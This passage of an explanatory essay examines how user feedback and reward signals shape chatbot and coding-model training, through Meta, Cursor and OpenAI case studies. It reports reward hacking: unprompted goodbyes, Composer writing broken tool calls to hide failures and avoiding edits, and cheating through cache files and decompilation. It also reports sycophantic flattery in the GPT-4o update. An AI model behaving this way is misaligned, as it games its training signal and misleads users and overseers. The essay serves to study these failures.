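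Reward models also went out of date quickly. One trained on data up to 23 September 2024 agreed with annotators on 60.8 per cent of live-chat comparisons from its most recent batch, but on only 50 to 51.3 per cent from the October, November and December batches. Chance agreement would be 50 per cent. Other outdated reward models scored 51 to 55 per cent on newer live chats, and mostly 55 to 60 per cent when annotators judged saved conversations.

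This is distribution shift within weeks. Annotators often disagree about which answer is more engaging, which lowers every score, but disagreement alone doesn't explain why the September model did about ten points better on its own batch. Adding new comparisons fixed the problem. The December reward model scored 66.9 per cent on its own batch and about as well as its predecessors on the old ones. A company that collected judgements once and kept training against them could soon be optimising something close to noise.

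Meta also found that its own choice of prompts could skew the data. It wanted to train its model on hard prompts, and at first chose those whose answers scored low on average. But long conversations scored lower regardless of difficulty, so this method selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. Meta then switched to prompts where the model's answers varied widely in quality.

Saved conversations can also pass on an old model's habits. In one experiment, Meta hid all emojis from the reward model so that it could not favour them, but the average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Nie and colleagues attribute the increase to the saved chats used as prompts, because their earlier turns contained emojis for the new model to copy.

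### Rewarding "love" reactions

Another team at Meta used people's reactions directly in training. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes work on the general Meta AI chatbot, where people can attach a heart, called a "love" reaction, to an answer. Only about one message in a thousand receives one. The reactions are concentrated in recommendations, personal writing and emotional conversations, and people often use them to end a chat.

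The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether an answer would get a heart. They counted every answer without a heart as a negative example, so a satisfied user who never reacted looked the same as a dissatisfied one. They raised the share of examples with hearts to 10 per cent, which gave the reward model more positive cases but did not make the people who leave hearts more typical of users overall.

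The reward model predicted changes in hearts very well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on users. Training on its scores caused more problems. The researchers trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety, but gave the heart reward a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to the three versions.

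| | No heart reward | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million messages, approximately | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent rise for the strongest version amounts to 280 more hearts per million messages. The researchers' interval for the weaker version, roughly 1 to 19 per cent, is probably too narrow because they randomised users but treated every prompt as independent, and one person can leave many hearts.

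Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, because people tend to leave hearts when they say goodbye. The strongest version sometimes said goodbye when nobody was leaving, in one example repeatedly to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. This reward hacking came directly from people reacting at unusual moments.

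Hearts also increased unevenly, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, which already produced many of them. Someone who asks for help with a spreadsheet and never leaves a heart had little influence on this training, but would still get the more cheerful and, by the annotators' standard, less helpful model.

The reward model also sometimes gave correct refusals low scores, which is consistent with the Chatbot Arena votes against refusals. Filtering unsafe examples out of its training data helped only slightly, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. This worked only partly, and safety violations rose by more than a percentage point. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones.

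People who left more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week, which is partly why the researchers chose this signal. This is only a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and return. The published results don't show whether the versions trained on hearts kept more users.

Nie and colleagues also came to distrust users' reactions as a training signal. They found that people usually skip the thumbs button after a clarifying question and press it after the final answer, which trains a reward model to favour long answers over clarifying questions. The balance of positive and negative reactions also differs between romantic role-play and requests for pictures, so a reward model can score well based on the topic alone.

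### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Programmers give a different kind of feedback, because they keep code that works and delete or complain about code that doesn't. Cursor first trained on such behaviour with Tab, a feature that suggests the programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the method with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion earns on average

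0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25 per cent. The real reward was more complicated. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative changes, people accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) with fewer interruptions.

Cursor later applied the idea to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle that can give users a new version every five hours. The company collects billions of tokens of interactions with the current version, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model, checks it on standard tests and releases it. Because the cycle is so short, nearly all the data come from the model being trained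 or one only hours older.

In a comparison on live users, edits by the newly trained version of Composer 1.5 were 2.28 per cent more likely to remain in the user's code, users sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and responses took 10.3 per cent less time. Cursor did not publish the number of users or any measure of uncertainty, so the first two gains could be smaller than they look.

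The "real users" here are only some of Cursor's users, because the company does not train on data from anyone who has Privacy Mode on, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Team members have it on by default, and their administrators can lock it, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*. Willison (2025) reported in May 2025 that, according to Cursor, half of its users had it on. That share may have changed, but the rewards probably still come disproportionately from people who work alone, as GitHub's Copilot data do.

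Data from Cursor's users now helps train a general model as well as a coding tool. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* describes the general model, which was built with SpaceXAI and released in July 2026. Its training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, among them records of how developers work with AI. The training data also covered science, research papers and other office work, so it isn't clear how much of the programmers' habits carried over to the model.

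### Broken tool calls and avoided edits

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a "tool call" in a set format. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call, so those examples could never earn a negative reward. As a result, Composer learned to write broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate, but the behaviour could arise without any plan. In a simplified case, success earns +1 and failure −1. On a hard task, the model writes a valid call 95 per cent of the time and a broken one 5 per cent, and its valid attempts fail four times out of five. Those attempts average −0.6, so training makes them less likely. The broken calls never reach training, and because the probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, their share grows.

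On an easy task where nine valid attempts in ten succeed, the average is +0.8, so training favours valid calls and makes broken ones rarer. The model therefore breaks calls mainly where it would otherwise fail, and the most useful failures are missing from the developer's records. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples.

The other failure came from the reward, not from missing records. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so a bad edit could lower that reward, while a clarifying question could not. Composer began to ask questions when an edit was risky. Cursor wanted the model to ask when a request was ambiguous, but the reward did nothing to discourage unnecessary questions. The company says the editing rate would have fallen steeply if it had not intervened. It noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

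A reward of zero thus taught Tab to stay quiet at the right moments but taught Composer to avoid work. Cursor had chosen when Tab should stay silent instead of making a suggestion, whereas a quirk of the reward accidentally determined when Composer would hold back. Rewarding hearts halved the number of follow-up questions from Meta's model, while Cursor's reward led Composer to ask more clarifying questions. Both models moved towards behaviour that the feedback rewarded or did not penalize, largely regardless of whether users needed the questions.

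The broken tool calls are the clearest direct evidence that a model can learn its developer's rule for excluding data, but they come from one company's account, with no figures for how often the calls occurred and no controlled comparison with the rule removed. Similarly, if a chatbot's developer left every refused conversation out of reinforcement learning, training would never penalise a refusal, and the model could learn to refuse questions it usually answers badly. Fallbacks like Anthropic's carry less of this risk because a separate classifier decides when to reroute a request, so the model has less influence over that decision.

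### Whether real users catch what simulations miss

Cursor's argument for training on real users is that people are harder to simulate than computers. Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but argue that cheating is harder to get away with because users who need working code will object, whereas in a simulation a cheating model gets a higher score.

Meta learned from live traffic that its characters often replied in English to people who wrote in Hindi, and that its reward model favoured English answers. It collected new examples and comparisons to correct this, and failures on a set of hard cases fell from 75 to 1.5 per cent. Nobody had to anticipate the problem, but enough Hindi speakers had to be using the product for Meta to find it. The same method would miss such a problem in a language whose speakers couldn't get an account.

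The claim about cheating is less convincing. Cursor says it found Composer avoiding edits through monitoring, which also works in simulations, and does not mention complaints from users. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the model's main reinforcement learning took place in simulated Cursor sessions. There, the company noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or using only the terminal and ignoring its other tools, and added rewards to correct such habits.

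Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives more striking examples of cheating, from artificial tasks in which the model had to rebuild features deleted from a program. In one task it recovered a deleted function's description from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Automated monitors caught both, so Cursor could see the cheating as well as the higher score. Simulation also keeps the cheating model away from customers.

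Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but the condition is hard to meet. Hearts came from real users, yet increasing the number of hearts produced unwanted goodbyes.

Production tests are more useful when they measure something other than the reward. Version 12's failure was visible because it was trained using annotators' preferences but tested on how much people used it. If Han and colleagues had looked only at hearts, the strongest version would have clearly won. They found its problems through a separate helpfulness score and by reading its answers. Cursor's check on whether edits survive in the code is better than a count of thanks, because programmers can usually find out whether code works. But if that check also supplies the reward, the model may learn to make small, safe edits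 that nobody bothers to remove.

Meta's tests lasted a week, which was too short to show whether a version gradually changed who used the characters. They also couldn't include anyone whom Meta's rules had already kept out. But Meta could measure the effect of some of its selection rules by training one version with the 3 per cent cap on each character and another without it, then giving each to a random group of users, as it did with fresh and old prompts.

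## What two OpenAI incident reports reveal

Meta's live test exposed the failure of version 12, but OpenAI's live tests favoured a model it had to withdraw within days. That model, an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, flattered people so heavily that users protested. A year later, OpenAI had to explain why its newer models kept mentioning goblins. Its reports on both incidents describe how a reward signal shaped a model's behaviour, and the second also describes how one model's answers fed into the next model's training. OpenAI did not compare models trained under different access or usage policies in either case.

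### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update also made ChatGPT validate people's doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. On Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

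OpenAI trains ChatGPT with several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It did not disclose what the primary signal measured or how it weighted each signal.

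The company called this an "early assessment" and did not blame the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI thinks that changes that each looked beneficial may have caused the problem when combined.

An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 0.2 points above a flattering one, while the ratings signal scores the flattering answer 0.5 points higher. If the ratings get a fifth of the total weight, the honest answer still leads by

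0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.06

Now suppose memory lets the model tailor its flattery to each user, which raises the flattering answer's lead in the ratings to 0.9. The honest answer then trails by 0.02. Without the ratings signal, the honest answer would have stayed 0.2 ahead, with or without memory. A developer who tested each change separately would have found nothing wrong. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so in general.

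Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs ratings and then optimized ChatGPT too heavily for that model's scores. A standard reward model learns from comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, whereas a thumbs rating concerns only one answer. A thumbs-down may therefore reflect a hard question or the user's bad day, and the reward model has to estimate how much of the rating is due to the answer itself.

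Lambert also wonders who regularly presses thumbs-up, since satisfied people, unlike frustrated ones, have little reason to rate an answer. OpenAI did not describe these raters in its reports on the incident. Lambert quotes OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, who suspects that sycophancy results when people rate answers to their own prompts, as ChatGPT's users do. Shapira and colleagues suspect much the same.

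### Why OpenAI released it

OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update. They picked a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety, then tried these with small groups of users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought that an update called HH felt off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold HH back because a few experts disliked it, even though it did well on OpenAI's measurements. The company released HH because users had reacted well to it, and later called this the wrong decision.

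OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a sycophancy test, which might have given the experts numbers to cite. The omission was strange because OpenAI's Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. The OpenAI safety tests that could block a release concentrated on malicious users rather than ordinary users who enjoy compliments.

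The user tests were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI compared versions partly by thumbs ratings, which had also supplied one of the rewards in training, so the ratings could rise without any improvement, as hearts did at Meta. Return visits were a more independent check, since OpenAI has not described them as a reward, but they also failed to reveal the problem. Someone who enjoys flattery may well press thumbs-up and come back the next day.

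Average ratings can also hide harm to a small minority, like the vulnerable users in Williams and colleagues' experiment. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07 per cent of users. At that rate, a test on 100,000 users would include about 70 such people.

Critics suspected that OpenAI had made ChatGPT flattering on purpose to keep people using it. Lambert disagreed, calling the incident an error in training and evaluation, and wrote that the people who train models' behaviour at the leading companies were not thinking about user retention at all. Six months later, Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the rate at which people returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI by April 2025. Both accounts can be true, because a company that releases the version people return to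 most can favour engaging behaviour even if nobody trained for it, much as in Krueger and colleagues' simulations.

OpenAI's spokesperson told the newspaper that the company watches whether people return because return visits show that ChatGPT is useful to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI would have rejected HH if return visits had stayed flat, since users also preferred HH's answers.

The complaints that got the update withdrawn came from ChatGPT's most vocal users, who were not a representative sample either. OpenAI has not published the share of all users who disliked HH. Lambert suggests that HH may have been a better assistant for most purposes and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the user tests may have measured the average correctly, and OpenAI's mistake was to base its decision on that average.

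### Other possible causes

The system prompt may also have contributed. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*, reported that the prompt had told the model to match the user's "vibe", and that OpenAI changed it after the complaints. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), Aidan McLaughlin, who designs models at OpenAI, said that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. In its longer report, OpenAI mentions the system prompt as a quick remedy but not as a cause. The remedy's success doesn't show whether the original prompt contributed, because an instruction not to flatter could suppress a habit that came from training.

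Timing is a bigger problem for any explanation based on the April ratings signal. OpenAI's leaders were already getting odd emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. GG, the version OpenAI restored, dated from late March, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count it among the sycophantic ones. Altman complained that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, in a post that Willison quotes. If OpenAI first used thumbs ratings as a reward in HH, those ratings can't have made GG sycophantic.

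It is also uncertain whether HH was the first. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, understood the company to mean that it was. But *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account OpenAI published a few days before the longer one, described thumbs feedback as one of the ways the company teaches its models and did not suggest that this was new. OpenAI may have used the ratings differently before, such as to choose examples for a model to imitate.

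OpenAI's public account of the warnings also differs from what its employees told the Times. According to OpenAI, its hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees said that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts can be true if the discussion took place outside the formal tests, but they suggest different remedies. OpenAI needed a better test if nobody had identified the problem, but if its own experts had, they needed more say over the release.

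### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good. It also planned an early-testing phase for users who volunteer to give feedback. These volunteers will probably be enthusiasts, so the phase would help most with problems that enthusiasts notice.

OpenAI also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction because it had focused too much on short-term feedback. That might help if users tire of flattery after a month, but it would help less with users who grow attached to it. In the trial that OpenAI ran with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the participants who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, yet they would look like successes by a measure of long-term use. The trial did not assign people to different amounts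 of use, so unhappy people may simply have used ChatGPT more.

OpenAI did not promise to stop using ratings as a reward. In *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, Mowshowitz (2025) considers this the main omission and thinks the company should use ratings only to assess models. According to Georgetown Law, by July 2025 OpenAI had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged an independent check of them.

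Later models improved. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusions. Stanford psychiatrists and Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. These improvements don't show whether OpenAI changed how it used ratings, because other training could have produced them.

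Some users found GPT-5 cold and felt they had lost a friend. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. The accompanying goals included a 5 per cent rise in daily users by the end of the year. In December Altman told employees to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals", according to a Wall Street Journal article that Low (2025) reposted. OpenAI still had a commercial reason to rely on such signals, although it can use them without rewarding flattery.

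OpenAI also responded by letting people choose among several personalities, reasoning that no single default could suit 500 million weekly users. One of these personalities, Nerdy, led to the next incident.

### The goblins

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked its answers for verbal tics. It found that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that the creatures mostly appeared in metaphors and that the company was not especially alarmed. When use of the words jumped again with GPT-5.4, OpenAI investigated properly.

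The Nerdy personality produced only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its goblin mentions, about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. The personality's system prompt, which told the model to be playful and to acknowledge the world's strangeness, partly explains the difference. But the passages of the prompt that OpenAI published do not mention goblins, and goblin mentions were increasing with each release.

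The company then used Codex to compare answers to the same task that did and did not mention goblins or gremlins. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned the creatures in 76.2 per cent of the datasets that OpenAI audited. This figure doesn't measure how much higher the scores were, but even a small advantage can matter when training applies it many times.

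OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt. But as goblins became more common in Nerdy samples during training, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. Suppose goblins appeared in 78 of every 10,000 Nerdy answers and 1 of every 10,000 others. If both rates double, Nerdy answers still account for two-thirds of the mentions, but goblins appear twice as often for all users.

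Some of the model's answers then went into the examples that later models learned to imitate. OpenAI searched the examples it had used for GPT-5.5 and found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with suspiciously frequent mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most mentions of frogs were legitimate. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

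OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. As a stopgap, the company added an instruction to Codex that began "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", as quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. The instruction allowed exceptions when the creature was clearly relevant.

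### A small segment and the whole product

Hardt's equation for retraining treats each context separately, so a distorted source for one context would not affect the others. But a reward that applied to the Nerdy feature, which accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses, spread the goblin habit to responses for people who had never selected Nerdy. Nerdy's share of training could have been much larger than its share of use. OpenAI has not disclosed the training share, so nobody outside the company can calculate how much training it took to spread the habit.

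If style can spread in this way, an access policy could affect people it doesn't apply to. If a company trains heavily on conversations from a few vetted laboratories, ordinary users might get answers in a laboratory's clipped style, even when they ask about recipes. The goblin incident makes this plausible for turns of phrase, but it provides no evidence that knowledge or judgement would spread as easily.

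It also provides no evidence about what users like. OpenAI designed the Nerdy reward to score how well an answer fitted the personality, and doesn't attribute the goblins to users' ratings. People who selected Nerdy had asked for a playful tone, but not for mentions of gremlins. OpenAI says the habit passed to the next model through answers that models wrote during training, so it didn't need users' chats to spread. Investigators did use data from real use to see where the goblins were concentrated.

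Other habits can still pass from one model to the next in the same way. OpenAI later trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text by GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, both of which had the goblin habit. A word filter can remove mentions of goblins, but it can't remove a habit with no telltale word, such as agreeing too readily. The filter can also create a gap in the data. If OpenAI had discarded every example that mentioned a pigeon, it would have lost some birdwatchers' questions as well.

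### How well each report establishes a cause

The goblin report is much stronger evidence about cause, largely because mentions of goblins are easy to count. OpenAI could compare answers to the same task, identify the reward that favoured the creatures, and track how often the word appeared during training with and without the Nerdy prompt. It published no comparable figures on flattery. When it withdrew HH, it reversed all of the update's changes at once, so the rollback couldn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of memory, fresher data or the other changes.

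Even the goblin account has gaps. OpenAI writes only that the evidence "suggests" that the habit spread from Nerdy training. It reports that goblin mentions became rarer in GPT-5.4's reasoning version after the Nerdy personality was retired, but this would have happened whatever had caused the habit. If Nerdy accounted for two-thirds of mentions and its users switched to the default, mentions would fall by about two-thirds without any change to the model. The increase in GPT-5.5 is better evidence that the habit had got into training. But that model's training began before OpenAI found the cause, so it may have included the faulty reward as well as the contaminated examples, and OpenAI doesn't separate their effects.

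For either incident, the decisive experiment would be to retrain the model without the suspected reward and change nothing else. OpenAI has not reported doing this. It may have considered the expense unjustified once the problem was gone. Without that experiment, outsiders have to rely on the company's interpretation of records they can't inspect. Mowshowitz quotes the AI commentator John Pressman, who complained that OpenAI had given too little detail on GPT-4o to distinguish a minor deployment mistake from an emergency.

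Companies also have more to lose from some explanations than from others. A report about goblins is almost good publicity, but a full account of sycophancy could be used in court, and by November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. OpenAI published its sycophancy reports before those lawsuits and made the unflattering admission that it had overruled its testers. But it left out the prominence of return visits, which the public learned about from employees.

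Both incidents came to light partly because users could see that something was wrong. If a model were slightly too agreeable with a few people, or slightly worse at questions nobody was allowed to ask it, users would not draw attention to the problem and there would probably be no report. Published incidents are therefore a biased sample of what goes wrong in training, and counting them is a poor way to estimate how often such problems occur.

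Legal cases may produce better evidence on GPT-4o. Florida's complaint against OpenAI presents sycophancy as a designed feature, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*. But the company statement it quotes, that GPT-4o had "skewed" towards overly supportive answers, describes a result rather than an intention. New York's attorney general has demanded documents about sycophancy and about how OpenAI keeps people using ChatGPT, according to Ynetnews' *IPO-bound OpenAI hit with new probe over ChatGPT safety practices*. The most useful documents would show the weight OpenAI gave to each reward signal in GG and HH, and any test results for versions of the update that left out the ratings.

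## How far other data can fill the gaps

Gaps in the data from users' conversations may do little harm if developers train mostly on other material, such as tasks written by experts, prompts written by AI models, simulated workplaces and problems with checkable answers. These sources supply most of the post-training data in the recipes that developers have published. If the pharmacologist's questions about venom never reach Anthropic's training data, the company can pay another pharmacologist to write similar ones.

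### What published recipes contain

The Allen Institute for AI used 2.27 million prompts to train its 7-billion-parameter reasoning model by imitation, according to *Olmo 3* (2025), its report on a family of open models. Only 83,054 of the prompts, or 3.7 per cent, came from WildChat, while maths, science and code made up about 72 per cent. Many of those problems appear up to 16 times with different solutions, so WildChat's share of distinct prompts was higher, though probably no more than about 9 per cent. In the next stage, which trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers, WildChat supplied a fifth of the 200,000 prompts.

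Even then, the WildChat users contributed only questions. DeepSeek's R1 model wrote the answers to the chat prompts used for imitation training. For preference training, the institute paired an answer from a large Qwen model with one from a much smaller Qwen model and treated the large model's answer as better. The institute didn't use users' ratings to make these pairs, so those ratings couldn't distort them.

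In *Rufus-Air*, Amazon researchers Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a model without collecting any new human judgements. They trained an open base model, GLM-4.5-Air-Base, on nine million examples from 17 public datasets, then ran several rounds of reinforcement learning. The result beat the official post-trained version of GLM-4.5-Air on every benchmark they reported except creative writing. But the training data still included material from users' conversations, since one of the 17 datasets includes prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M and another derives from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats.

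Cursor discloses less about its sources. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* says that the company chose the tasks in its simulated coding sessions to reflect the most common uses, but not whether any of the tasks came from users' requests. Even if none did, Cursor presumably learned which uses were common from its own traffic. Skewed logs can therefore affect a model by determining the mix of artificial tasks it trains on.

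NVIDIA also relies heavily on simulated environments. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) lists environments for maths, science, programming, search, chat and the use of software tools. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that, for a later model, NVIDIA added 2,847 training problems from past programming olympiads and similar contests. Each problem comes with a program that checks the solution.

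These recipes show that a developer can build a capable model with few user conversations. They are weaker evidence about how ChatGPT and Claude are trained, because the Allen Institute had no product with hundreds of millions of users. OpenAI and Anthropic have enormous logs and may rely on them far more.

### Requests that are scarce but not absent

If the log contains some suitable conversations, the easiest remedy is to give them more weight or take a set share from each group, as Meta did when it capped each character at 3 per cent of its sample. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend a version of this for ratings. A developer would sort the data by topic, by whether the user's claim is valid and by whether the user seems open to disagreement, then rebalance it so that it doesn't reward agreement when the user needs correcting.

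Their figures also show how rebalancing can backfire, since it changes how much each group's judgements count without improving them. In the Chatbot Arena data, the more agreeable answer won by 7.8 percentage points when little depended on the user's claim and by 16.3 points when a lot did. Among the paid workers behind HH-RLHF, the margin fell from 12.5 points to 2.9. Giving high-stakes conversations extra weight would therefore strengthen the preference for agreement in the Arena data and weaken it in HH-RLHF.

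Developers sometimes choose not to match real demand exactly. The Allen Institute removed or reduced the number of WildChat prompts that didn't suit its model, such as requests for images and excess simple greetings. It reports that this led to a qualitative improvement in the model's behaviour, but gives no figure.

### Subjects that users couldn't ask about

Weighting the data cannot restore a subject that a filter has removed completely, so somebody has to write new material. In *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super*, Mehta and Chen (2026) tested how much such material can add. They trained separate copies of NVIDIA's model on five sets of expert-built tasks, covering software, complex instructions, office tools, charts and business documents. Hidden tests graded the software tasks, and an AI judge graded the rest against the experts' answers or criteria.

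Every copy improved on the benchmarks chosen for its subject, by between 4.5 and 13.8 percentage points. The copy trained on office tools completed 27.5 per cent of tasks on AutomationBench, a test of office work, up from 14.8 per cent. It improved partly because it looked for information before acting more often. The share of tasks in which it never opened the inbox or the Slack chat fell from 74.3 to 41.2 per cent.

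Mehta and Chen work for Surge AI, which sells this kind of data and built four of the twelve main benchmarks. The model also improved on the other eight, so the benefit probably isn't limited to the company's own tests. However, Mehta and Chen didn't compare expert tasks with users' conversations, so the results don't show which would have improved the model more.

The results for the document copy suggest that data from a neighbouring subject can only partly fill a gap. This copy was never trained with office tools, yet it gained 8 points on AutomationBench. However, it broke at least one rule in 40 per cent of tasks, up from 34.7 per cent before training. The copy that was trained with office tools broke rules less often than before. If this carries over to science, a model trained on plant genetics might get better at reading toxicology papers without learning the precautions that toxicologists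 take for granted.

### How invented requests differ from real ones

Expert and synthetic prompts reflect what their writers think people will ask. Cursor's benchmark, CursorBench, uses sessions from its engineering team. Its typical task description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks Cursor examined. Its median solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public benchmarks.

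Models that score similarly on public tests can differ a lot on these tasks. GLM-5 and GPT-5.2 scored 66.9 and 68.3 per cent on SWE-bench Multilingual, but 42.7 and 56.5 per cent on CursorBench. Vague wording can't account for the whole difference, because the two benchmarks contain different kinds of work, and Cursor's engineers may not write like its customers. Still, a developer who had tried a model only on fully specified tasks could easily overestimate how well it would handle a colleague's two-line bug report.

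Studies of systems that look up documents to answer questions have found similar differences. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) compared real and synthetic queries for one such system in commercial use. Real queries averaged 7 words and synthetic ones 10 to 20. Judging by the synthetic queries, more than 90 per cent of questions would need extra processing by a language model, but only 27.8 per cent of the real queries did.

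*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) found that students' questions clustered around a few pages on topics such as timetables and exam deadlines, while generated questions ranged across the whole collection. A system that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the students' questions and 0.233 on the generated ones. The generated questions also always had an answer, because a model had written them from existing documents. A developer who used only such questions would have no examples of people asking for information that isn't in the collection.

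Both studies concern testing. There is much less evidence on training, but the Allen Institute ran one useful comparison, which started with 100,000 reasoning examples and added up to 100,000 more from various sources. Adding WildChat and the volunteer-written conversations in OpenAssistant raised the score on AlpacaEval, a test of general chat, from 19.0 to 38.5. Adding synthetic instructions written for invented personas raised it to 34.2. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, the real prompts raised the score from 35.7 to 48.8 and the synthetic ones raised it to 70.4.

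Real prompts therefore had a small advantage in ordinary chat, and synthetic prompts had a large one in the skill they were designed to teach. Some of the difference may come from the answers, because DeepSeek R1 answered the chat prompts and QwQ-32B answered the persona prompts. The most relevant experiment here would train one model on real questions from a normally blocked field and another on experts' guesses at those questions, but none appears to have been published.

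Developers can simulate the user as well as the request. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) compared 24 AI-simulated users with real people doing coding and writing tasks. The simulations missed some common behaviours and produced others that the real users didn't show. Combining simulators with different strengths narrowed the gap somewhat. Chang and colleagues found that changing only the simulator could shift a model's score on a customer-service benchmark by up to 23.7 points.

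Training simulated users on real messages can make them more realistic. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) trains a simulator on WildChat conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The simulator may learn to be vague, change the subject or mix languages, as *WildChat* (2024) reports real users doing. But it inherits WildChat's selection bias, so it can't represent people who never used that free service.

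### Skills without a checkable answer

Tasks that a program can check can best fill gaps in the data for subjects like maths. A developer can generate a million maths problems without users' help and grade the answers by whether they are correct, not whether somebody likes them. It is much harder to write a test for whether a chatbot gave good advice about a divorce.

Chang and colleagues began training with rewards that are hard to cheat, such as those for correct maths answers, and left the reward model for open-ended conversation until last. Before that final stage, the model had a win rate of 83.1 per cent on a set of hard prompts but only 38.6 per cent on creative writing, with another AI model judging its answers against those of an older GPT-4. The final stage raised the creative-writing figure to 53 per cent, compared with 60.3 per cent for the official GLM-4.5-Air.

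For that stage they used 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, which workers had written years earlier. They had tried a newer and more varied set of prompts, but the reward model couldn't score the answers reliably, and the model being trained got worse at scientific reasoning and following instructions. Collecting a wider range of requests therefore isn't enough if the developer can't judge the answers reliably.

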